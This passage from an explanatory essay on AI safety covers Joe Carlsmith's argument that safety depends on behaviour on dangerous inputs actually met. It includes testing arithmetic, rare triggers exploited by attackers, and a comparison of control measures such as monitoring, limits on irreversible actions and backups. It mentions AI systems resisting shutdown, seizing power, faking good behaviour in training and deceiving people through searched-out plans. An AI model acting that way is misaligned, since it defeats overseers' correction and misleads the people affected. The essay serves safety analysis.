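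The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers an argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that could make both asymmetries less worrying. He is responding to the fear that training gives AI systems strange motives that will lead to disaster in new situations. He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI an option to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. He argues that safety requires good behaviour only on the dangerous inputs the AI actually encounters, not on every possible input.

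Carlsmith compares this to sorting photographs of cats. Someone can alter a picture to fool an image classifier but not a person, which suggests that the classifier recognises cats in an inhuman way. The classifier can still be reliable enough for ordinary use, including on kinds of picture that were not in its training data. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some strange cases. The AI will be safe if none of those cases arises when a lie would be dangerous, or if its behaviour in them is odd but harmless.

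He proposes four steps. First, designers train the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it has no real opportunity to go rogue. Second, they make sure it is not faking good behaviour on those inputs. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new inputs. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue on the dangerous inputs it will meet. Throughout, they can restrict what the AI can do, which reduces the number of dangerous inputs.

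His argument is about motives, but it also applies to reasoning faults, since a fault does no harm if the input that triggers it never arrives. The argument is less reassuring the more dangerous inputs an AI meets. If it meets *D* of them and fails on each with probability *q*, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *q*)ᴰ. For a 95% chance of no failure, *q* must be below about 1/(20*D*).

| Dangerous inputs met | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed to show it with 95% confidence |
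|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |

Designers who restrict an AI's options so that it meets 100 dangerous inputs instead of a million need only a ten-thousandth as many tests. But the tests must resemble the dangerous inputs, and a realistic test of whether an AI will refuse to seize power may itself be dangerous. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an earlier essay in the same series, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and treats it as the most fundamental one in controlling an AI's motives.

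Rare inputs are a further difficulty because the inputs an AI meets can change. An attacker who learns fault B's trigger can send it at once, and the altered pictures that fool a cat classifier are harmless only until someone submits them. The agent's own search can also lead it to rare cases. If it is told to make money without lying, a thorough search for profitable plans may find one that deceives people without any false statements. Carlsmith accepts that this problem is real and that it gets worse as an AI has more ways to succeed.

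Carlsmith also thinks that safe behaviour will depend on motives that rule out certain actions whatever their results. Some theorists expect a rational agent to get rid of such motives because they make it exploitable or inconsistent. He is very sceptical of this. He observes that charm and energy seem to contribute more to success than immunity to clever bets, so the pressure on an agent to become consistent may be weak. If he is right, the weak incentive that lets some reasoning faults persist would also help to preserve useful restraints. He still describes reliance on AI systems with strange motives as extremely dangerous, and is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict.

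### What designers could do instead

These positions lead to different priorities. Christiano would let AI systems judge their own successors, with older versions monitoring the new ones. MIRI wanted a theory of good reasoning first, and the argument from zero-shot reasoning supports using proofs wherever a plan allows no second attempt. Dewey preferred AI systems that learn to reason from people and consult them when unsure. Carlsmith would restrict an AI's options and study how its behaviour carries over to new inputs. Each of these measures deals with the two asymmetries differently.

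| Measure | When a fault costs the agent little | When the first failure is permanent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testing | Works if the tests count losses to people | Works if a test contains the trigger before use | Misses very rare triggers |
| Limits on irreversible actions | Reduces the harm, whatever the agent's incentive | Works without knowledge of the trigger | Slows useful work, and someone must know which actions are irreversible |
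| Independent checks | Work if the checker counts losses to people | Work if they come before the action | The checker may share the agent's blind spot |
| Theory first | Could help designers foresee the fault | Could rule out some faults before use | May come too late, or not apply to trained networks |

The delivery agent has no reason to open the parcels, but a tester who did would find ruined medicine within a few tens of thousands of deliveries. The same number of tests would probably not reveal that an agent will erase a hospital's records on one input in a million. The hospital would do better to keep a backup that the agent cannot change. This doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's reasoning or guess which input triggers the erasure.

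Such limits become harder to keep as an agent becomes more useful. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but it may not be able to undo the harm from a wrong drug dose, so an agent that chooses doses has to act irreversibly or leave the final decision to someone else. If a doctor approves every dose, the agent saves less time, and the hospital has a reason to drop the approval after a few thousand doses without a mistake. Those doses would be little evidence against a fault that appears once in a million. According to Rice and Manheim, most people in this debate favour work on several approaches at once, so they disagree mainly about how much effort each deserves.
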